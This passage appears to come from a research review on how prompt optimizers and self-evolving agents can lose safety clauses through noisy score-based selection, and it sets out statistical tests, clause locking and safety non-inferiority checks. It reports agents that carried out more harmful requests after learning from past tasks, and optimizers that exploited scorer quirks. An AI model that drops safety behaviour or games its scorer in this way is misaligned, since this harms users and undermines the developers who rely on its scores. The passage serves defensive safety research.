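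GEPA's overstatement was so large partly because it had more candidates to choose from. Scoring a prompt on a small selection set takes less compute, so starting from one sentence, the 16-question runs built a pool of 91 prompts, compared with nine in the 256-question runs. The overstatement grew with the number of candidates and shrank with the number of questions, as the formula predicts, but the formula underestimated its size. On TREC it predicted 14.1 points for the 16-question runs, and the actual figure was 26.5. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was generally 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction.

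The extra search may also explain why GEPA's real gains were no smaller with 16 questions. MIPROv2 had nearly the same proposals to choose from with either set, and on TREC the larger set roughly doubled its real gain. In three of MIPROv2's ten 16-question runs, six to nine instructions tied for first place. MIPROv2 kept the first one, which was the starting prompt, but with a different tie rule it could have replaced that prompt for no reason.

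These results concern the scores the optimizers use for selection, not their published performance. Agrawal and colleagues measured GEPA's gains on separate test questions. Other work also finds that a good part of the gain is real. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the tuning questions and 5.2 on the test questions. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that GEPA raised held-out accuracy on competition maths from 85.2% to 90.8%, a significant difference.

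Chance can sometimes explain the whole gain. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compared the gain from the best of many prompts with the gain to expect if none of them were better than the original. On one test, the best prompt raised accuracy, averaged over the classes, by 0.7 points, but chance alone would have raised it by 0.8. The only significant differences on that test were five losses.

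### Why stricter rules did not help whole runs

An obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting an edit. Hu and Tang tried three ways to do this in their preregistered study. The first accepted the winning edit only if it passed a significance test. The second chose the winner on half of the selection questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third shrank each measured gain by an amount calculated from a pilot study.

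None of the alternative rules reliably produced better final instructions than simply keeping the higher score. With 16 questions, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points lower on average (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1) and the split-half rule ended 1.6 points lower, though neither difference was significant. The significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of the gain on TREC for the two models because it was too strict for so few questions. Over eight runs with the smaller model on TREC, it accepted only two rewrites, neither harmful. The simple rule accepted 22, and 18 of those didn't lower held-out accuracy.

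The stricter rules did better when Hu and Tang tested them on one decision at a time, with fresh questions for each. With 16 questions, the simple rule lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and 58% of the edits it accepted were harmful. The pilot-based rule did 0.77 points better per decision, mainly because it accepted far fewer edits. This advantage disappeared in whole runs on reused questions, possibly because the current prompt's lucky score already makes new edits harder to accept.

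*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) also suggests that optimizers benefit less from rejecting bad edits than from trying many. On a logic task with one new prompt per round, always accepting the new prompt did about as well as accepting it only if it passed a check (p = 0.44). Choosing from five new prompts per round did significantly better than always accepting (p = 0.0014). But trying more candidates also strengthens the winner's curse.

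All these comparisons use task accuracy as the measure of a rule. A rule that rejects almost every edit is a poor way to improve a prompt, but it would keep almost every safety clause. Hu and Tang's negative result is therefore no argument against setting a stricter standard for deleting a safety clause than for other edits.

None of the starting instructions in Hu and Tang's study contained a safety clause, and they didn't measure safety. They used fairly small models on tasks with simple right answers, and did not test agents or coding. Each GEPA and MIPROv2 result comes from only five runs, and Hu and Tang added four of the eight runs from a refined instruction after seeing the first four. On GSM8K, as many as 9.8% of the answers differed in correctness between runs that scored the same starting instruction, even though the model always chose its most likely next word. That is about the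 share assumed in the deletion example for removing a clause.

### Safety loss in self-evolving agents

Some agents save lessons from past tasks and use them in later ones. Several studies show that these self-evolving agents can become less safe as they learn. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that summarised its successful strategies over three rounds of software tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before these rounds and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt.

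Harmless experience can have the same effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had agents built on seven models learn only from ordinary tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. All seven carried out more of the harmful tasks after learning. For GPT-4o on web-browsing tasks, the share it carried out rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the saved experience with extra system instructions of the same length, the share was 38%, so the longer prompt doesn't explain the rise. The individual cases they read suggest that the saved lessons described how to complete tasks but seldom when to refuse them.

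Anyone who chooses between learning methods by task performance alone can miss an increase in harm. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on sequences that mixed harmless and malicious tasks. Learning improved performance on the harmless tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on the malicious tasks in 17.

These studies show that an agent can become less safe while learning from its own work, but they don't show that noise is the cause. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the agents lost no safety instructions and became less safe because of what the learning process added to their prompts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), discusses cases where an agent keeps updates because they were useful and the selection omits relevant constraints, but calls this only a "possible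 mechanism" for a gradual loss of safety.

It follows from the arithmetic that an optimizer that proposes deleting safety clauses and selects on task score alone should sometimes delete one because of a chance difference in score. No published study appears to have isolated this effect or measured how often it occurs.

The closest evidence concerns a different part of the prompt, the placeholder that marks where the question should go. *DP-ES* (2026) reproduces the log of the optimizer DP-OPT working on school maths problems. The starting prompt contained the placeholder, but 21 of the 33 new prompts in the log left it out, as did two of the three that the optimizer selected. The scoring program added the question automatically when the placeholder was missing, so leaving it out carried no automatic penalty. After the placeholder disappeared from the selected prompt, it didn't return. A safety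 clause that doesn't affect the score could disappear in the same way. But this is a single run, and the log doesn't show whether the selected prompts won by chance or because their other changes helped.

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes an optimizer that treats business rules as fixed constraints. It discards any prompt that breaks a rule, or gives that prompt a score of zero, so a gain in accuracy can't make up for a lost safety or policy requirement.

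### When the clause really does lower the score

An optimizer may also delete a safety clause because the clause really does lower the task score. The deletion is then a correct response to an incomplete score, and removing the noise would make it more certain. If a clause lowers the score by two points, the prompt without it scores strictly higher 82% of the time on a test of 256 questions.

A safety clause could plausibly make an assistant worse at harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that agents with saved examples of refusals carried out fewer harmful tasks but also refused more harmless ones. Mao and colleagues built a tool that removes unsafe steps from an agent's saved procedures, and found that it sometimes removed steps needed for later harmless tasks. The appliance assistant's clause could have a similar effect, if the five-question drop came from refusing harmless questions.

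A clause can also conflict with an edit that really improves the score. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, GEPA's gain on competition maths came with a prompt that told the model to give only the final answer in a box, and the average reply shrank from 1,104 tokens to 727. A similar instruction in the appliance assistant's prompt might help the scorer find the answer, but it would leave no room for a warning about a dangerous repair.

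A single winning deletion is weak evidence that the clause lowers the score. On 16 questions, a deletion wins outright 42% of the time if the clause lowers the score by two points and 33% of the time if it has no effect, so a win raises the odds of a real effect by a factor of only 1.3. Even with 256 questions, the factor is only 1.8. The developer would get much stronger evidence from a direct comparison on held-out questions, with and without the clause in the same carrier.

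To learn how often an optimizer deletes a safety clause by chance, researchers could put the clause in one starting prompt and a placebo clause in another, then run the optimizer many times on each. If it deletes the safety clause no more often than the placebo, the safety content is probably not the reason for the deletions. The size of the selection set is another clue. In the table of single deletions, if a clause lowers the score by two points, going from 16 to 256 questions raises its chance of being deleted from 42% to 82%. If a clause has no effect on the score, the chance rises only from 33% to 46%, and no larger selection set would raise it above 50%.

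## Setting the test a deletion must pass

The developer can keep the safety clause by default and delete it only on strong evidence that it lowers performance, rather than choosing whichever prompt scores higher. The developer will then more often mistakenly keep a clause that lowers performance than delete one that doesn't.

### Who has to prove what

A keep-if-better rule accepts a deletion if the prompt scores higher without the clause. A keep-unless-shown-costly rule accepts it only if a test at the 5% level shows that the clause lowers the score. The test is one-sided because only a lower score is a reason to delete the clause. The table shows the results when an optimizer proposes deleting each of ten clauses and tests each deletion on fresh questions, 10% of which are discordant.

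| Rule | Questions per test | Average number deleted if no clause affects the score | Chance that all ten of these stay | Average number deleted if each clause costs two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | 16 | 3.3 | 2% | 4.2 |
| Keep if better | 256 | 4.6 | 0.2% | 8.2 |
| Keep unless shown costly | 256 | 0.5 | 60% | 2.6 |
| Keep unless shown costly | 2,000 | 0.5 | 60% | 8.8 |

The stricter rule also keeps more of the clauses that lower accuracy. With 256 questions, it keeps over seven in ten of those that lower it by two points. That would be a poor trade-off for ordinary edits, and Hu and Tang found that stricter rules didn't improve whole runs. But wrongly deleting a safety clause is more serious than wrongly keeping one, because a deleted clause may never be restored, while a kept one loses a few correct answers until someone tests it again. The rule does let useless clauses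 pile up, so the developer should review old ones from time to time.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) also puts the burden of proof on the change. In its formal model, an agent adopts a change only if validation gives enough evidence for it, and otherwise stays as it is.

If a loop keeps every edit that scores better, reusing the same selection set slows the losses but does not stop them. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calculates that such a loop accepts an average of 2.9 worthless edits out of 25 and 6.5 out of 1,000, assuming independent errors and no ties.

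Some optimizers also subtract points for long prompts, which counts against every clause from the start. One penalty in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* subtracted 0.025 points for each word beyond 300. In a prompt already over that limit, the appliance assistant's 21-word clause would lower the score by about half a point.

### A test that allows constant checking

An ordinary significance test needs a fixed number of questions, so a loop can't stop as soon as the result looks clear. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that allows constant checking. It works like a series of bets on the new prompt:

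1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Run both prompts on a question, and ignore it if both are right or both are wrong.
3. If only the new prompt is right, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the current prompt is right, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the new prompt as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the questions run out first, keep the current prompt.

If the new prompt is no better, each discordant question is at best a fair bet, so the stake averages no more than 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. This limit applies to the whole run, so checking the stake after each question doesn't push the chance of a false acceptance above it. Eight wins in a row are enough for acceptance (1.5⁸ = 25.6), and a single loss raises the requirement to ten wins.

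ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, with a second model editing their prompts. Each run used 40 questions to select edits and 120 separate ones to check the accepted edits. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and deleting it was the only large improvement available. Keep-if-better accepted 3.0 to 3.4 edits per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no improvement on the separate questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement. It also needed about 18% fewer evaluations, 1,712 instead of 2,080 for one of the models.

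In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models answered at temperature 0.7. Keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring evidence before accepting an edit rather than from PACE's particular test.

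The planted improvement raised the score by more than 50 points, so it is a poor model for a clause that lowers the score by two. On 40 questions, PACE can accept an edit only if it is at least eight questions ahead, a lead of 20 points. If a clause lowers the score by two points and 10% of questions are discordant, the prompt without it wins 60% of the discordant ones. But PACE's default bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 for a win and 0.5 for a loss, so the stake tends to grow only if the new prompt wins more than 63%. PACE would therefore delete this clause less than half the time, however many questions it used. A smaller bet, which multiplies the stake by 1.2 for a win and 0.8 for a loss, has about an 84% chance of detecting the two-point difference within 2,500 questions.

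As ZayxShawn points out, the 5% limit applies to each proposal, not to the whole run. An optimizer that proposed deleting the same harmless clause 20 times would have up to a 64% chance of getting it deleted. The developer can prevent this by giving each clause one stake that carries over between proposals instead of restarting at 1. The 5% limit then covers every attempt on that clause, as long as each attempt uses new questions. Raising the threshold from 20 to 200 would make the 5% limit cover ten clauses combined.

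### Correcting scores after a search

After an optimizer chooses a prompt, the developer still needs a reliable score for it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a method called SIREN, which starts from a fixed shortlist of candidates and a set of questions that the search never used. It splits these questions at random into two parts, uses one part to give better candidates more weight, and scores the weighted mixture on the other. It averages the results over ten splits and estimates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions.

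Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 open models, two optimizers and two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The top candidate's own score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value. For maths prompts found by random search, that score correctly showed in 21 of 44 cases whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, and SIREN did so in 42. For law prompts found with DSPy, both were right in 40 of 44 cases.

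The reference value uses SIREN's own weighting, so part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points comes from a difference in what the two methods measure, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. At the default setting, a candidate that scores ten points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so SIREN's figure is close to an average over the shortlist. A developer who will ship one prompt can more simply score that prompt on fresh questions. SIREN also begins after the search has ended, so it can correct the score of a prompt that has lost its safety clause but can't prevent the loss.

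Selection can also make an optimizer's choice look worse than it was. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* covers 12 optimizer runs on detecting toxic comments in six languages, scored by accuracy in whichever language did worst. The best of each run's other candidates beat the optimizer's final prompt by 2.1 points on average, but the researchers had picked that candidate from several noisy scores. They then repeated the selection using half of the test questions and compared the winner with the final prompt on the other half, over 200 random splits. The apparent 2.1-point loss became −0.1, and the 95% interval excluded a loss above 1.1 points. This result covers one task and one model, and a single run could have detected only a much larger loss.

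A developer trying to find which of ten clauses lowers performance the most can split the questions in the same way, using one half to identify the clause and the other half to measure its effect.

### Measuring the false-alarm rate

All these methods assume, for example, that errors are independent and that the model doesn't change during the test. The developer can check these assumptions with a null test like Kaplan's, which compares something unchanged with itself. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Phantom Gains*, a study of self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They evaluated an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B exactly as they did the trained versions.

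With one answer per question at temperature zero, the untrained copy appeared to lose the ability to solve nine of 200 maths problems and gain the ability to solve six others. Sending requests one at a time reduced the share of changed results from 8% to 2%, so most of the changes came from how the server batched requests. Without the untrained copy, a researcher could have concluded that training destroyed more skills than it added.

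One such check is not enough. One measure of newly acquired skills had a false-alarm rate of zero in a single comparison of the untrained model with itself, but 5.8% over 110 comparisons. Estimates were unstable with four evaluations of the untrained model and steady with nine. These figures come from training a single family of models, so they don't apply directly to prompts.

For a prompt optimizer, the null test is a fake deletion, in which the two prompts are identical. If 11 fake deletions in a row fail to pass, the false-alarm rate is probably below 24%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 in a row. Comparing repeated runs of one prompt with each other takes fewer model calls. Xu and colleagues got their 110 comparisons from 11 evaluations this way, but comparisons that share an evaluation are not independent.

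Agents need these checks most, because their scores vary so much between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied automatic harness editing. GPT-5.4 mini with the same starting harness scored 59.4% on 89 tasks in one experiment and 56.9% in another, even though each figure was an average of two runs. After editing, scores on 34 held-out tasks changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points for three models. Each task result was worth about 1.5 points, so no change was larger than about one result. These changes don't show an improvement, but they don't rule out a modest one.

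Agents that learn from experience can vary more between runs. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran web-browsing agents three times per setting, with and without a memory of past tasks. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons, although three runs give only a rough estimate of it. One memory method raised the average score by 1.5 points when the tasks were in their usual order (p = 0.23) but lowered it by 4.5 points when they were shuffled. So an optimizer that deletes a clause after one sequence of tasks might have kept it after another.

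How much of this variation matters depends on the decision. For one proposed deletion, the two prompts are fixed, so the developer needs only enough questions and repeated answers to compare them. Showing that an optimizer usually preserves safety clauses would require many complete runs. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Resolution Hypothesis* that comparing two optimizers that differ by 3.4 points, the median lead in published results, takes between 5 and 23 runs of each, depending on the benchmark. They also rescored every prompt and skill file from 16 runs on command-line tasks. The optimizers' own records showed gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the rescored changes were between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

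### Why a deletion also needs a safety test

Even a perfect test of task performance can't show whether the assistant is safe without the clause. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), another study of automatic harness editing, warns that benchmark gains don't show that a system is safe to deploy.

A deletion should therefore have to pass two tests. The task test must show that the clause lowers the task score. The safety test, a non-inferiority test, must show that removing the clause doesn't raise the share of unsafe replies by more than a margin fixed in advance. If removing the clause actually raises that share by more than the margin, the deletion has at most a 5% chance of passing the safety test, however much the task score improves.

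The safety test needs its own questions, because ordinary customer questions include few dangerous repairs. Let m be the margin and q the share of safety questions on which only one of the two prompts gives a safe reply. If removing the clause makes no difference, the number of questions for 80% power is

n = 6.18 q/m²

If q is 6%, the test needs about 930 questions for a two-point margin and about 3,700 for a one-point margin. To show that fewer than one reply in 1,000 is catastrophic, the developer needs about 3,000 replies, none of them catastrophic.

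Small safety tests can raise false alarms as well as miss real harm. Xu and colleagues first checked refusals with ten prompts and found a ten-point loss of safety after self-training, but the loss disappeared with 50 prompts. When they repeated the check three times, safety fell by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and only the 11.5-point fall was significant. They conclude only that any change is smaller than about 11 points, which would be far too imprecise for a two-point margin.

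Scoring a specific behaviour can reduce the noise. In a preliminary analysis, Zeng and colleagues found that how often coding agents ran checks without hiding the error messages was 13 to 57 times less noisy than pass-or-fail results. For the appliance assistant, the equivalent would be scoring whether a reply about a dangerous repair contains a warning. But Zeng and colleagues caution that more of the right behaviour doesn't necessarily mean more solved tasks. Similarly, a warning won't protect many customers if it comes after full instructions for opening a microwave oven.

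### Locking, scoring and restoring clauses

The simplest protection is to lock the clause. A program stores it outside the text that the optimizer may edit and inserts it before every test. *HarnessCompass* (2026) restricts an editing agent in a similar way, but to keep the edits general rather than to keep them safe. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that a harness edit deserves the same care as a code change in safety-critical software, including enforced safety rules and a way to undo the change.

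Locking the clause needs no extra model calls and prevents all chance deletions, but it doesn't guarantee that the clause will keep working. A new rule requiring short answers could still lead the model to omit the warning, so the final prompt still needs a safety test. Locking also preserves a badly worded clause that the developer would be glad to improve.

Another option is to include safety in the score, which would push the optimizer to keep the clause or find a better one. But a gain in accuracy can then offset a loss of safety. If the score is 90% task accuracy and 10% safety, a two-point gain in accuracy offsets an 18-point fall in safety. Using the lower of the two scores would avoid this trade but could add noise. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, scoring prompts by their worst group of questions roughly tripled the gain expected from chance, partly because each group contained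 only some of the questions.

An optimizer may also exploit the safety scorer. Zeng and colleagues examined large published gains and found that adding one sentence to the original prompt reproduced a median of 90% of the gain, usually because the sentence suited a quirk of the scoring. If a safety scorer checks for the word "technician", the optimizer may settle on a prompt that puts that word in every reply.

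The developer can also wait until the optimizer has finished, then restore each missing clause to the final prompt and keep it there unless its deletion passes both tests. This catches clauses that disappeared during a rewrite, and it tests them in the prompt that customers will get. It requires a lot of testing, though, because each missing clause needs its own pair of tests. A program that searches for the exact text will also report a paraphrased clause as missing, and a restored clause may contradict a newer rule, so someone has to read the whole prompt. In most cases, the sound procedure that requires the least testing is to lock the clauses during the search, run the safety test on the final prompt, and test a deletion only if there is a particular reason to want it.

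### One deletion from proposal to verdict

Suppose the developer has not locked the clause about dangerous repairs. The optimizer proposes a prompt that drops the clause and adds a rule about quoting the manual's page numbers. The new prompt answers two more of the 16 selection questions correctly. To separate the effects of the two edits, the developer compares the new prompt with a version that restores the safety clause.

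The task test uses up to 2,500 fresh questions and the smaller bets, with factors of 1.2 and 0.8. It stops after 1,410, when the assistant has answered 85 questions correctly only without the clause and 56 correctly only with it. At that point 1.2⁸⁵ × 0.8⁵⁶ is 20.1, just over the threshold. Measured accuracy is 2.1 points lower with the clause, which probably overstates the true difference slightly because the test stops when the results favour deletion. A rule based on task score alone would now delete the clause.

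The safety test uses 1,000 questions about dangerous repairs, and a judge model marks whether each reply warns the customer and recommends a technician. The deletion passes only if the 90% interval for the increase in unsafe replies lies below a margin of two percentage points. On 40 questions, only the prompt with the clause gives a safe reply, and on 5, only the prompt without it does. Removing the clause therefore raises the number of unsafe replies from 12 to 47. That is an increase of 3.5 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 4.6, so the deletion fails and the clause stays.

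| Step | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Optimizer's comparison on 16 questions | 32 |
| Task test: 1,410 questions, two prompts, marked by a program | 2,820 |
| Safety test: 1,000 questions, two prompts | 2,000 |
| Judging the safety replies | 2,000 |
| Total | 6,852 |

Running the safety test first would have given the same result after 4,032 calls. That order is usually better, since a deletion is more likely to fail the safety test if the clause works as the developer intended.

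If the counts had been 20 and 16 instead of 40 and 5, the increase would have been 0.4 points with an upper end of 1.4, and the deletion would have passed both tests. The developer should still read the 20 replies that became unsafe, in case they all concern gas boilers. The developer would also need to recheck the result after changing models. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, four prompts produced significant gains on one model, but none of those gains held on either of two others.

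Although the clause stays, it probably does lower the score by two points. The developer can look for a wording that gives the same warning but loses fewer answers, and compare it with the current clause on both sets of questions.
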